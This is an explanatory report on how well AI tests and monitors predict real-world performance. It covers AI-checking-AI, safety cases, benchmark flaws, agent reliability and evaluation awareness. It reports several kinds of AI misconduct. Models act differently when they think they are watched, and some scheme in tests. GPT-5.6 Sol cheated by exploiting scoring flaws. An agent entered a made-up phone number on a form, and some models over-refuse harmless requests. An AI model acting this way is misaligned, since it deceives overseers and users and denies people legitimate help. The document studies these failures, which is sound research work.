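The argument depends on two further premises. First, checking is often easier than doing. Finding the rule on medical travel costs in a long manual takes skill, but seeing whether an answer agrees with the rule takes much less once both are on the screen. Second, an AI monitor can read everything, while people can read only a sample. At two minutes each, the benefits assistant's 30,000 monthly conversations would take people 1,000 hours to read, the full working time of about six employees.

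Suppose that, in the same invented case, an AI monitor flags 90% of the 180 wrong answers and mistakenly flags 1% of the right ones. Staff would then have to read about 460 conversations instead of 30,000, and the monitor would miss 18 wrong answers. That is a large improvement on an annual audit that found nothing.

But the calculation assumes that the monitor's mistakes are unrelated to the assistant's. If the monitor also applies the mistaken rule that travel costs never count, it will pass all of those answers. If it shares the assistant's error in half the cases, 99 wrong answers get through instead of 18. Two models from the same developer, or from different developers who trained them on much the same text, may well share errors. The agency could give the monitor the benefit rules and have experts check a sample of the answers it passes, but then it would need the experts again. An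 AI monitor that reads only conversations also has no access to what the claimant later wrote on the form.

A deeper worry is that some models may be capable enough to behave differently when they think someone is watching. A developer who uses one such model to certify another needs a reason to trust the first. People who favour AI-assisted testing reply that the checker can be an older, weaker and better understood model. Measurement is needed to establish how far a weaker model can check a stronger one.

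### Releasing no faster than anyone can check

If testing cannot speed up enough, companies can release models more slowly. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued for this in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), where "the frontier" means the most capable existing models. According to a summary by the news agency ANI, he proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination across the industry on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed only to the first. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed that the frontier needed pacing and promised to match that commitment.

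The case for coordination is that competition can discourage longer testing. A company that delays a model for three months of extra tests may lose customers to a rival that doesn't. Each company might prefer that all of them tested for longer, but none would want to go first. Promises by individual companies do not remove that pressure, although they make it easier for outsiders to see who gives in.

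A rule to release "no faster than we can check" also needs some way to decide when the checking is done. Some developers look to the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. Engineers in other dangerous industries have used safety cases for decades. Britain made operators of offshore oil installations write them after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. The operator has to make the case, and the regulator can reject it. Under a fixed checklist, an operator who ticks every box has met the requirement, even if the list omits the hazard that later causes an accident.

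The author of a safety case starts with one claim and breaks it into smaller ones until each rests on evidence that someone can inspect. For the benefits assistant, the main claim might be that claimants who use it lose no more of the money due to them than claimants who telephone the office. To support it, the agency would have to show that:

- the assistant answers questions correctly when real claimants ask them, including the elderly and disabled;
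- claimants understand the answers and fill in their forms accordingly;
- the contractor repeats the tests before every change of model;
- somebody would notice within a month if any of this stopped being true.

The contractor's score of 92% supports only part of the first item, and the agency has no evidence for the second or the fourth. Before anyone goes hungry, a reader of the draft can see that this evidence is missing.

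*Safety Cases* (2024), by Clymer and colleagues, distinguishes four arguments a developer might make for the safety of the most capable models: the model cannot cause a catastrophe, outside controls would prevent one, the model could cause one but would not, or trustworthy AI advisers judge it safe. The first is the simplest to test, but it gradually stops holding as models improve. Developers then have to rely on claims about controls and behaviour, which have less mature tests. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) applies the approach to training, before any decision on release. This makes sense because a model that uses software tools during training can already do damage.

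Safety cases have failed badly in other fields. In 2006 a Nimrod, a British military aircraft with a safety case, caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found the safety case full of errors and traced many of them to a general assumption that an aircraft with a long record of safe flight must be safe. Whoever writes a safety case wants to conclude that the system is safe, so the method depends on reviewers with the skill and authority to reject the case, and few such reviewers exist for AI.

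Delaying a release can also harm people. In the experiment by Gosciak and colleagues, caseworkers answered far more questions correctly when they saw accurate suggestions. If a real assistant helped as much, each month of further testing would leave claimants with worse service. The suggestions were simulated, so nobody knows how large the loss would be, but it would fall on the people the delay is meant to protect. Advocates of pacing have to show that delay prevents more harm than it causes, which is hard to do without good tests.

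Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, does not think the whole industry needs to slow down. A few days after Amodei's essay, he pointed to Meta's decision to delay a model in its Muse series over safety and security concerns, the Indian broadcaster ETV Bharat reported. The implied argument is that a company that knows its own model can delay it without holding back safer ones and without an agreement among competitors, which might well break competition law. This depends on each company finding the problem and then acting on it against its commercial interest. One delay at Meta shows that a company can do this, but not how often companies fail to.

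Pacing frontier releases would only partly solve the problem in hospitals, banks and benefits offices, because they mostly use products built on models already released. A hospital can set its own pace by accepting a new model only after repeating its own tests. It can do this without a treaty, as long as its supplier keeps the old version running in the meantime.

### Five questions of fact

This disagreement is partly about values, such as how much risk claimants should bear for a better service, but much of it depends on facts that someone could find out.

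1. Do test scores predict performance in use? If they do, the critics' argument loses its main premise. To find out, one needs scores and field results for the same system.
2. Do tests still work on agents, and on models that recognise a test? If not, slower release buys little, because three more months of the same tests will give the same unreliable answer.
3. Does monitoring catch failures before they have done much harm? Both the FCA's approach and the argument from slow adoption assume that it does, or soon will.
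4. Can AI systems do the checking? What matters most is whether they miss the same errors as the systems they check, and a high average score would not reveal that.
5. Do organisations lack methods, or do they lack the duty and the access to use the ones they have? Holding a manager liable can make her run a test that exists. Where nobody has yet invented the test, liability will not produce it by the release date, and the case for waiting is stronger.

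## Do test scores predict how a system performs in use?

Researchers seldom measure the same system both on a test and in real work, so direct evidence on the critics' main premise is scarce. They have studied much more thoroughly whether tests measure the qualities they are meant to measure, which is called construct validity. If a test of "medical reasoning" mostly measures something else, a hospital has little reason to expect the top scorer to reason well about patients.

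### How an exam can mislead

Nobody can observe legal skill or clinical reasoning directly, so test designers choose tasks to represent these abilities and a rule for scoring the answers. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) lists several ways to judge whether the resulting score supports claims about the ability itself. Evaluators can check whether the tasks cover all the important parts of the ability, whether they resemble what the system will do in use, and whether scores predict later performance. Scores should also agree with scores on other tests of the same ability and differ from those on tests of unrelated abilities.

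A licensing exam can pass these checks when people take it but fail them when a language model does. The bar exam, which most American lawyers must pass before they practise, covers a small part of a lawyer's job. It works fairly well for people because a candidate who has learnt enough law to pass can usually also read a client's letter, notice that a date is missing and call to ask for it, so the exam doesn't need to test those abilities. A language model may recall the law better than any candidate and still not notice the missing date. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) repeats a similar objection from Narayanan and Kapoor, that lawyers don't spend their days answering exam questions and that such exams overweight what language models are good at.

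A system can also reach the right answer in a way its designers did not foresee. Eriksson and colleagues describe a program that detected collapsed lungs on X-rays with high accuracy. It had largely learnt to spot the chest drain that doctors insert as treatment, but the patients who most need the diagnosis do not have a drain yet. When researchers removed the images with drains, the program's performance fell by more than 20%.

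### A review of 445 benchmarks

To find out how often designers guard against such failures, Bean and colleagues began with 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search for language model benchmarks left 2,189. A small language model then screened out papers that clearly did not qualify, such as those that measured only a model's speed, which left 522. Twenty-nine experts read those and kept 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one.

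| Weakness | Share of the 445 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Contested definition of the quality measured | 37% (47.8% of the 78.2% that gave a definition) |
| No evidence that the benchmark is valid | 46.6% |
| Questions chosen at least partly because they were easy to obtain | 39.3% |
| No estimate of uncertainty or statistical test | 84.0% |

A definition is contested when researchers disagree about it, as they do about how to define "harmlessness". Another 22% of the benchmarks gave no definition. A convenience sample, meaning a set of questions that were easy to obtain, can be unintentionally unrepresentative. Bean and colleagues give the example of a mathematics exam taken without calculators. The examiners chose numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a model's score would not predict how it handles larger numbers.

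Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only 31.2% of the papers compared their benchmark with a more realistic setting, which is the closest thing to a check on performance in use.

These shares describe what designers did and reported. They don't show that any given benchmark is wrong, since a test without error estimates may still be a good one. The reviewers also had to use judgement. When two of them read the same paper, as they did for 46 papers, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review did not cover tests that companies publish without peer review or tests in specialist journals, which may include some of those that matter most to hospitals and banks.

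Eriksson and colleagues, who work at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre but write in their own name, reviewed about 100 critical studies of AI benchmarks from 2014 to 2024. They sorted the complaints into nine groups, ranging from poor records of where questions came from to commercial pressure to top the rankings. One study found that only 4 of 24 leading language-model benchmarks came with the scripts needed to repeat the results. Another found no existing clinical benchmarks for the tasks for which clinicians most urgently wanted AI. Eriksson and colleagues found the studies by following citations from well-known critical papers, so they can't say how common the faults are. Under the EU's AI Act, benchmarks are expected to help establish whether high-risk systems are accurate enough, so the faults have legal consequences.

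### SWE-bench Verified: faulty scoring and contamination

Designers have tried to repair SWE-bench, the set of real software problems whose defects Apollo Research described. For each problem, the model receives a program's code and a description of a fault in it. The model writes a correction, which is then checked with automated tests that the model has not seen. In 2024 OpenAI had engineers review 1,699 of the problems, with three engineers reviewing each one, and published the 500 that passed as SWE-bench Verified. Developers soon routinely quoted scores on it when they released a model.

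Progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed by early 2026, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To find out whether the remaining failures lay with the models or with the test, OpenAI had at least six engineers review each of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), at least 59.4% of these problems had flawed tests that reject correct solutions.

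Some of the software tests were too strict. In one problem, the tests required a function called "get_annotation", a name the description never mentioned, so a programmer who fixed the fault but called the function something else would fail. Other tests covered more than the task described, including one problem where the description included only one repair but the tests checked three.

OpenAI picked these 138 problems because a strong model often failed them, so the 59.4% fault rate does not apply to the other 362. Even if those 362 were all sound, about 82 of the 500 problems, or 16%, would be faulty. If nobody could pass the faulty ones without luck or inside knowledge, a perfect programmer would score about 84%, only three points above the best model.

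Some models were contaminated, meaning that their training data contained the test questions or their answers. This was hard to avoid because the problems and their solutions come from public software projects. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In its working notes on one of them, it recalled a setting from a later version of the software. The hidden tests required that setting, but the problem description did not specify it. OpenAI then used another model to question GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about the benchmark. For some problems, each of the three could reproduce the original human-written fix or details of the description word for word.

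Faulty tests in SWE-bench Verified lower scores and contamination raises them, by amounts that differ from model to model, so adding or subtracting a fixed number of points can't correct an 80% score. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting results on the benchmark and urged other developers to do the same.

The benchmark is still available. Epoch AI, which runs 484 of the 500 problems, labels it "Flawed" in *SWE-bench Verified*, but called its error rate "relatively low" in a separate analysis. Both descriptions can be fair, because a 16% error rate matters little when one model scores 30% and another 70%, but makes it very hard to tell which of two models at 80% is better.

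A correction can also pass every test and still be bad work. METR (2026) had four maintainers, the people who decide which changes enter a software project, review corrections that passed SWE-bench Verified. They would have rejected many of them. Critics need this kind of evidence for their main premise because it compares a test result with a professional's verdict on the same work. Trials of chatbots with patients make a similar comparison in medicine. But METR's four maintainers came from three projects, covering 95 of the 500 problems, which is too few to establish how large the difference is in general.

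### The error bar

Even a benchmark with no faulty questions and no contamination gives an imprecise score, because it contains a limited number of questions. Suppose a model answers 80% of 500 questions correctly. On another 500 questions of the same kind, it would score slightly higher or lower. The standard error, which measures the typical size of this chance variation, is

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 500) ≈ 0.018, or about 1.8 percentage points.

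Multiplying the standard error by 1.96 gives a 95% interval of about 3.5 points either side of the measured 80%, so the model's true score on questions of this kind probably lies between 76.5% and 83.5%. The evaluator needs four times as many questions to halve the interval.

When two models each score around 80% on separate sets of 500 questions, their scores must differ by about 5 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. A two-point lead on a leaderboard could therefore be due to chance, while the six-point rise on SWE-bench Verified is just large enough to make that unlikely.

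Evaluators can compare two models more precisely if both answer the same questions, because they can then look only at the questions on which the models differ. Suppose that out of 500 questions, there are 20 that only model A gets right and 10 that only model B gets right. Model A leads by 2 points, but the margin of error is about 2.1 points, so the models could still be equally good. This calculation requires the results for each question, which the published scores don't provide.

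A system that answers all 500 questions correctly could still have a true error rate as high as 0.6%, again with 95% confidence. At 30,000 conversations a month, that rate would mean 180 wrong answers, the same number as in the invented benefits example.

All these calculations assume that the test questions are a random sample of the questions that matter. Two in five benchmarks rely at least partly on convenience samples, so their scores can be biased even when the error bars are small. Adding more questions of the same kind would shrink the error bars without correcting the bias.

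### Saturation

A saturated benchmark no longer separates the leading systems, and benchmarks can saturate quickly. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) recounts that models outscored people on SuperGLUE, a set of language tests, within eighteen months of its introduction.

Evaluators may also keep using a benchmark after it stops working. By 2023, scores on RealToxicityPrompts, which tests whether a model produces hateful or offensive text, no longer distinguished between several versions of OpenAI's GPT. The benchmark was still widely used beyond 2024, according to *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026).

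A test can measure little further improvement once models score near the maximum. If the leading models solve 49 of a test's 50 problems, a much better model can score only two percentage points higher.

*EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites a study of 60 widely used benchmarks that found high or very high saturation in 29. The rate was only somewhat lower among benchmarks less than two years old (42.9%) than among those more than five years old (54.5%). A benchmark can saturate well below 100%, for instance if the remaining questions are faulty and every leading model stalls at the same score.

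In a simple model by Esposito and Zhang, a question helps to separate the leading systems in proportion to φ(θ − c) × (1 − z), where θ is the question's difficulty, c is the ability of the best models, and z, between 0 and 1, is how far the question has leaked or developers have trained for it. φ is highest when difficulty equals ability and falls as the gap between them grows in either direction. A question that every model solves, or that none can, therefore doesn't help to rank them. If all the leading models solve 90 questions on a 100-question test and none can solve 5, only the other 5 affect the ranking.

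As models improve, test questions become too easy, and only highly skilled people can write hard enough replacements. Esposito and Zhang assume that the cost of each new question rises at an increasing rate. This is plausible, but their evidence on the price of expert labour comes from micro1, a platform that supplies it.

A company may pay for a test that will measure its own models. Epoch AI commissioned expert mathematicians to write FrontierMath, a collection of hard problems. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) reports that OpenAI paid for it and that the two organisations kept their partnership secret until OpenAI released its o3 model. OpenAI promised only verbally not to train on the problems. The paper offers no evidence that OpenAI broke this promise, but outsiders could not check.

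When nearly every system scores close to the maximum on a test, this matters less to someone who wants a minimum standard than to someone who wants a ranking. A hospital that requires 99% accuracy on drug interactions would be pleased if every product reached that level. The test would no longer help the hospital choose between products, but it could still show whether an update had made one of them worse.

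### What rankings and correlations can support

Defenders of benchmarks can accept most of these faults and still argue that a buyer needs a ranking more than an exact score. If faulty questions lower all models' scores equally, the best model should still rank first.

Benchmarks rank systems well when the differences are large, but the order can depend on how the evaluator runs the test. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared some of their rankings with those from HELM, a broad benchmark suite. A correlation of 1 would mean the two rankings were identical, and 0 would mean they were unrelated. The average correlation was 0.74 on ten benchmarks. It was 0.25 on four others, probably because HELM shows models worked examples first and Desai and colleagues did not. Only three models appeared in both sets, so these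 averages are rough, but they suggest that a change in instructions can reorder a leaderboard.

Another argument for relying on test scores is that different tests tend to agree. If a model does well on ten tests written by ten different teams, faults in any one of them matter less. Desai and colleagues set aside eight benchmarks that were saturated or sensitive to formatting, and found that rankings agreed across tests of ability. But a test of reasoning often agreed with a test of knowledge as closely as with another test of reasoning. The tests seem to measure some general ability, and the labels "reasoning" and "knowledge" add little. The scores can therefore help a buyer who wants a strong all-round model, but they don't help find a narrow weakness such as the benefits assistant's mistake about travel costs.

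Safety tests were much less consistent in how they ranked models. Among benchmarks of bias or of refusing harmful requests, many pairs of rankings had correlations near or below zero. Desai and colleagues warn that this doesn't prove the tests are bad, since safety may consist of several distinct qualities. But a buyer still can't treat a good score on one safety test as evidence of safety in general. Models that more reliably refused harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, so a bank that chose an assistant for its score on refusing harmful requests might find that it also refuses harmless requests from customers.

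The way a test is scored can matter more than its subject. In the statistical analysis by Desai and colleagues, a shared format predicted agreement between two benchmarks about twice as strongly as a shared subject did. One popular test, BBQ, is meant to measure social bias. For example, it describes a man and a woman who both go to the gym and asks which of them is strong. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model can get this wrong because it is prejudiced or because it reasons badly. Model rankings by accuracy on BBQ agreed more closely with rankings from reasoning tests than with those from other bias tests. Yet BBQ is often the only bias test that developers report when they release a commercial model.

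Agreement between tests also does not establish that they predict performance in use. Ten benchmarks made up of tidy, self-contained questions may agree perfectly and all fail to measure the same things. Desai and colleagues compared tests only with other tests, and left out any that involve more than one exchange with the model.

### Better design and its limits

A third reply is that these problems are understood and researchers have proposed ways to address them. Bean and colleagues offer a checklist for test designers, which includes defining precisely what the test is meant to measure, sampling questions to represent the whole task, keeping some questions secret and studying the errors that models make. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* proposes that evaluators publish every question with every model's answer, so that others can find faulty questions.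 Its companion archive already holds more than 10.7 million answers from 444 models. With such records, researchers could compare two models question by question.

Publishing the questions also makes contamination more likely. Esposito and Zhang would therefore publish the procedures but keep the live questions private, under independent governance. The proposal for open data treats contamination as a manageable drawback. Both positions could be right, since an evaluator can release old questions and withhold those still in use.

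OpenAI's experience suggests that knowing the remedies for flawed benchmarks is not enough. When it gave up SWE-bench Verified, it recommended a newer and harder benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. The best score on SWE-bench Pro's 731 public problems rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited the new benchmark as well, estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of the problems were broken, and withdrew its recommendation. If that estimate is right, the best model must have passed broken problems that make up at least a tenth of the total, perhaps because some of the tests were too lax. Artificial Analysis, a firm that ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied answers from the projects' histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

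Benchmark failures have at least become easier to find. OpenAI used both AI agents and engineers to examine SWE-bench Pro, and noted that until recently such checks were too expensive or impractical at this scale. But by then, SWE-bench Pro scores had already been circulating for months.

### Open-world evaluations

Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) argue in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* that better benchmarks will not be enough, because benchmarks can overstate and understate ability at the same time. They overstate it because any task precise enough for a computer to mark is also precise enough for a developer to train on, and real work is messier. A model that always guesses, for example, will gain marks on a multiple-choice medical exam but mislead a doctor who relies on it. Benchmarks understate ability because an agent may fail for a trivial reason,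 such as being blocked by a CAPTCHA, and because evaluators who run hundreds of tasks can't afford to spend $1,000 on each.

In an open-world evaluation, an agent attempts one or a few long tasks, usually in a real setting. People may help it past obstacles unrelated to the ability being tested, and experts read the record of what it did instead of relying on a score. Kapoor and colleagues had an agent build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store, which meant writing a privacy policy, filling in Apple's forms and getting the app through review. The agent succeeded, though it needed human help once, avoidably, after it lost track of where it had stored some login details. The trial cost about $1,000. Development accounted for $25 of that, and nearly all the rest was spent on repeatedly checking whether Apple had finished its review.

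The result supports the claim that benchmarks can miss what agents are able to do, but a single success is weak evidence of how often an agent would succeed. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge this and add that such trials cannot reliably rank models, because one agent's results may vary more between runs than two agents' results differ from each other. They want to know what is possible under good conditions, so that governments and companies have time to prepare. But a hospital or benefits office needs to know what usually happens under ordinary conditions, when nobody is available to help the agent, so the reasons benchmarks overstate ability matter more there than the reasons they understate it.

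Reading the record is still useful to deployers. The agent had entered a made-up phone number on the form for Apple's review. An automatic check on whether the app reached the store would have counted the run as a success.

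## Can tests still measure agents and models that recognise a test?

An agent's early mistake affects every later step, whereas a model's answer to one exam question does not change the next question. An agent that rebooks an airline passenger, for example, looks up the ticket, changes it, reads the result and then chooses its next step. If the job takes 50 steps and the agent gets each one right 99% of the time, it finishes without a mistake in only 0.99^50, or about 61%, of attempts. Agents can notice and repair some mistakes, so they may complete the job more often than that, but a test of single steps would not show how much more often.

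Test designers also have to build the agent's surroundings, such as a booking database and simulated customers, and they often get these wrong. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) cites a check of ten popular agent benchmarks that found flawed tasks in seven. An agent that did nothing passed 38% of one set of airline tasks, presumably because leaving the bookings alone was sometimes correct.

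Language models often play the customers in tests of agents. Caban describes an experiment that compared these simulated customers with real people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. The agents' success rate varied by up to nine percentage points depending on which model played the customer. Simulated customers asked more questions than real ones and were more polite. They made agents look worse than they were on hard tasks and better than they were on moderately difficult ones. Agents also served speakers of African American Vernacular English worse than speakers of standard American English, a difference that a benchmark with only standard-English customers would miss.

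Caban argues that such losses multiply. If a test loses 30% of its validity through flawed tasks, 20% through unrealistic customers and 25% through poor marking, it keeps 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.75, or 42%. He offers this as a rule of thumb, and he could not quantify the quality of marking for any benchmark he examined.

### What an average success rate hides

Agent benchmarks usually report the share of tasks completed in a single run. If an agent succeeds in 90% of runs and the runs are independent, it has about a 43% chance (0.9^8) of succeeding in eight runs out of eight. A hospital that gives such an agent the same job on eight days has about a 57% chance of at least one failure.

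An average score also doesn't show how failures are spread across tasks. An agent that succeeds nine times in ten at every task scores 90%, and so does one that always succeeds at 90% of the tasks and always fails at the rest. A manager can avoid giving the second agent the tasks it fails, but nobody can predict when the first will fail.

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues at Princeton measured this difference in 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA has 165 tasks for a general assistant, such as finding facts on the web and working with files. In τ-bench's airline tasks, agents handle refunds and cancellations for simulated customers. The group used only 26 of these 50 tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24.

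Each model attempted every task five times. The researchers scored its consistency on each task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of attempts that succeeded. Five successes score 1, four score 0.36 and three score 0.04. Five failures also score 1, since a user can plan around an agent that always fails the same task.

Consistency was low in all the models. Overall reliability, which also covers how well agents handle changed conditions and predict their own failures, improved only slightly over 24 months of releases. It rose moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Most models handled technical faults well, such as a tool that stopped responding, but many did worse when the researchers merely reworded the instructions. Small models were often at least as consistent as large ones, perhaps because a large model has more ways to attempt a task.

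Recent models' stated confidence matched their success rate more closely, although on GAIA they became no better at telling which of their attempts had failed. The newest models also broke fewer rules. Wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation, which matters to the banks that have begun to deploy agents. An average success rate would count a wrong charge the same as a badly formatted answer or a deleted database.

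Consistency can fall as agents become more capable, even though an agent that never fails is perfectly consistent. An agent that used to fail at a task every time and now succeeds half the time has gone from a consistency of 1 to 0. Part of the poor result on GAIA may therefore reflect agents that have started to solve harder tasks some of the time, though a deployer still can't leave those tasks to them.

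Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that two benchmarks cover little of what agents do, and that they tried only one software set-up on each. They also ran each task only five times, which is few. Roig (2025), in *Towards a Standard, Enterprise-Relevant Agentic AI Benchmark*, a paper from the software company Kamiwaza, ran 570 tasks eight times on most of the models tested. The paper's formula for the uncertainty in the measured spread between runs, 1/√(2(R − 1)) for R runs, gives about 35% for five runs and still about 27% for eight.

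How much reliability an agent needs depends on whether someone checks its work. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent which succeeds at 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably at the rest may be useful to someone who reviews its output, but unacceptable if it acts alone.

### Ruling out a rare failure

In high-stakes work, failures far rarer than one in ten matter. Suppose an agent passes n independent tests without a single failure. If its true failure rate is p, the probability of such a clean record is (1 − p)^n. The highest rate still compatible with the record, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this probability 5%:

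(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, which gives p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 clean tests, the failure rate could still be as high as 1%. Apollo Research's example of a mature safety claim, a bad outcome in fewer than 1 in 10,000 cases, would need about 30,000 clean tests to support it. If one test fails, the tester needs about 47,000 in total.

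A developer can run 30,000 short questions cheaply, but the trial in which an agent published an iPhone app cost about $1,000, so 30,000 such trials would cost about $30 million. No practical amount of testing is enough to rule out the most severe failures. Rabanser and colleagues note that American aviation regulators aim for no more than one catastrophic error per billion flight hours, which would take three billion flight hours without one to demonstrate by testing alone. Engineers in aviation and nuclear power therefore also model how each part might fail, which is much harder to do for a language model.

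Like the error bars on a benchmark score, the rule holds only if the tests are a random sample of the cases the agent will meet in use. Suppose the invented benefits agency runs 30,000 clean tests, of which 1% involve elderly or disabled claimants. That group has only 300 clean tests, so the assistant could still fail in up to 1% of their cases. If the agency then writes to pensioners about its new service and they come to make up half the users, the overall failure rate could be 0.5%. That is fifty times the original limit of 0.01%, even though the assistant has not changed. If a benefit rule or the model changed, the agency would have no limit until it tested again.

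The tests must also be independent. Thirty thousand rewordings of 300 questions provide much less evidence than 30,000 different questions, because the agent will probably get most versions of a question right or most of them wrong.

### METR's time horizon

METR measures how long a task an agent can handle, rather than looking for rare failures. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then has an agent attempt the same tasks. METR fits a curve to the agent's success rate, which falls as the tasks get longer. The time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. An agent with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time at tasks that take a skilled person two hours. The agent may work much faster than the person, and it may still fail quite often at tasks that take a person 20 minutes.

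The time horizon has no maximum score, so in principle it can keep separating better agents from worse ones after ordinary benchmarks have saturated. In practice, it is limited by the number of long tasks available. Only 5 of METR's 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or more, and METR considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable. If an agent solves four of those five, its true success rate on such tasks could be between about 28% and 99%. Adding longer tasks takes a great deal of work because people have to be timed doing them first. Timing three people on each of a hundred week-long tasks would require 12,000 hours of skilled labour.

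Agents can also cheat, for example by exploiting a flaw in how the test scores their work. In June 2026 METR's estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored the runs in which the model had cheated. The estimate is lower if cheating counts as failure than if it counts as success. Someone worried about misuse of the model might reasonably prefer a high estimate, but a hospital that needs the job done as asked should count cheating as failure.

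### How testers measure evaluation awareness

A model that recognises a test can cheat more easily. This recognition, called evaluation awareness, can distort results in either direction. A model might follow rules during a test but break them in real use, or it might behave recklessly in a simulation because its actions there have no real consequences. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) distinguishes between recognising a test, saying so and acting on it.

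The simplest way to measure recognition is to show a model the record of a conversation and ask whether it came from a test. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, did this with 12 models and 746 records, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use. The researchers, some of whom work at Britain's AI Security Institute, also asked the models indirect questions, such as whether anyone would suffer if the answer were subtly wrong. They report AUROC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1.

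The 12 models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest models tested from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each scored higher than the same company's older models. A model at the top of the range might recognise about 80% of tests while mistaking about 20% of real conversations for tests. In the worst case, it breaks a rule only when it thinks a conversation is real. If it breaks the rule in 1% of the conversations it thinks are real, it will do so in 0.2% of tests but 0.8% of real conversations. The upper limit given by the rule of three would then be four times too low, and 30,000 clean tests would only rule out failure rates above about 4 in 10,000.

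The method has weaknesses. Li and colleagues found that every model tended to judge conversations with Anthropic's Claude to be real more often than conversations with other models, mainly because of Claude's style. A tester who mixes conversations from several models can therefore rank the models wrongly. Questions that work well on one model can work badly on another. Asking a model whether something is a test may also prompt it to suspect one, so Li and colleagues treat their result as an upper bound on what a model would notice unprompted, provided it answers honestly.

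Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, so testers can also count how often that reasoning mentions a test. This gives a lower bound on how often models recognise tests, because a model may recognise one without mentioning it.

A third method is to look inside the model. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) examined six models whose internal workings are open to researchers. In all six, a simple statistical formula applied to the numbers the model computes as it reads could distinguish tests from real conversations better than chance. But at least 93.9% of each model's outputs contained no sign of awareness, and the internal signal hardly predicted which outputs would. The correlation never exceeded 0.19, where 1 is perfect agreement, and was mostly no better than for a random signal. The six models are much smaller than the leading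 commercial ones, so the results may not apply to those. The results do mean that a tester can't conclude that a model failed to recognise a test just because its reasoning doesn't mention one.

### What developers report

Stated awareness has become more common in leading models. Apollo Research found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in early 2025, reasoned about being in a test in up to a third of the runs that tested for scheming, the covert pursuit of its own aims. In September 2025 Apollo Research and OpenAI reported that stated awareness had risen from 2% to 20.6% during an experimental OpenAI training run. The forum post *Where we are on evaluation awareness* gives a rate of 10–15% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in audits of its behaviour, compared with 1–3% for earlier models. Li and colleagues cite a rise from 20% to 80% during Sonnet 4.5's training. Rates from different tests are not comparable,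 so a buyer can't use them to rank models.

Developers publish such findings in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. In its 2026 cards, Anthropic describes stated awareness in Claude Sonnet 5 as "significantly higher than in prior models" and awareness in Claude Mythos 5 as "significant, and not always verbalized". For Claude Opus 4.8, it mentions "some concerning hints". According to the blogger thezvi in *Claude Opus 4.8*, one measure showed more stated awareness in that model than in other recent Claude models, while results from Petri showed less. Anthropic appeared confident that the Petri result was wrong.

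Heidari and colleagues report that an outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on one of Anthropic's models because the model so often stated that it was in a test.

### How far awareness changes behaviour

Researchers disagree about how much it matters that models recognise tests. The strongest evidence that it does matter comes from experiments that weaken the internal activity associated with awareness of being tested and check whether the model behaves worse. The talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes one such experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5. When Anthropic suppressed features linked to fake or suspicious content, the model mentioned tests less often and misbehaved more.

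The effect in Claude Opus 4.6 was narrower. Anthropic reports, in a passage thezvi quotes in *Claude Opus 4.6*, that the altered model cooperated somewhat more with misuse and harmful instructions, but that other results changed little. Anthropic suggests that the model may be more willing to help with real misuse than tests indicate, or that its suspicion of a test may be part of how it recognises misuse. In the second case, the same request from a real user would also make it suspicious. An online summary of a later card, *Evaluation Awareness*, describes a similar pattern in Claude Mythos Preview, with little effect on deception or power-seeking.

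These experiments can't fully separate test awareness from ordinary caution. A feature that responds to suspicious content may help a model detect fraud as well as tests, so a model without it might behave worse because it no longer detects the test or because it no longer detects fraud.

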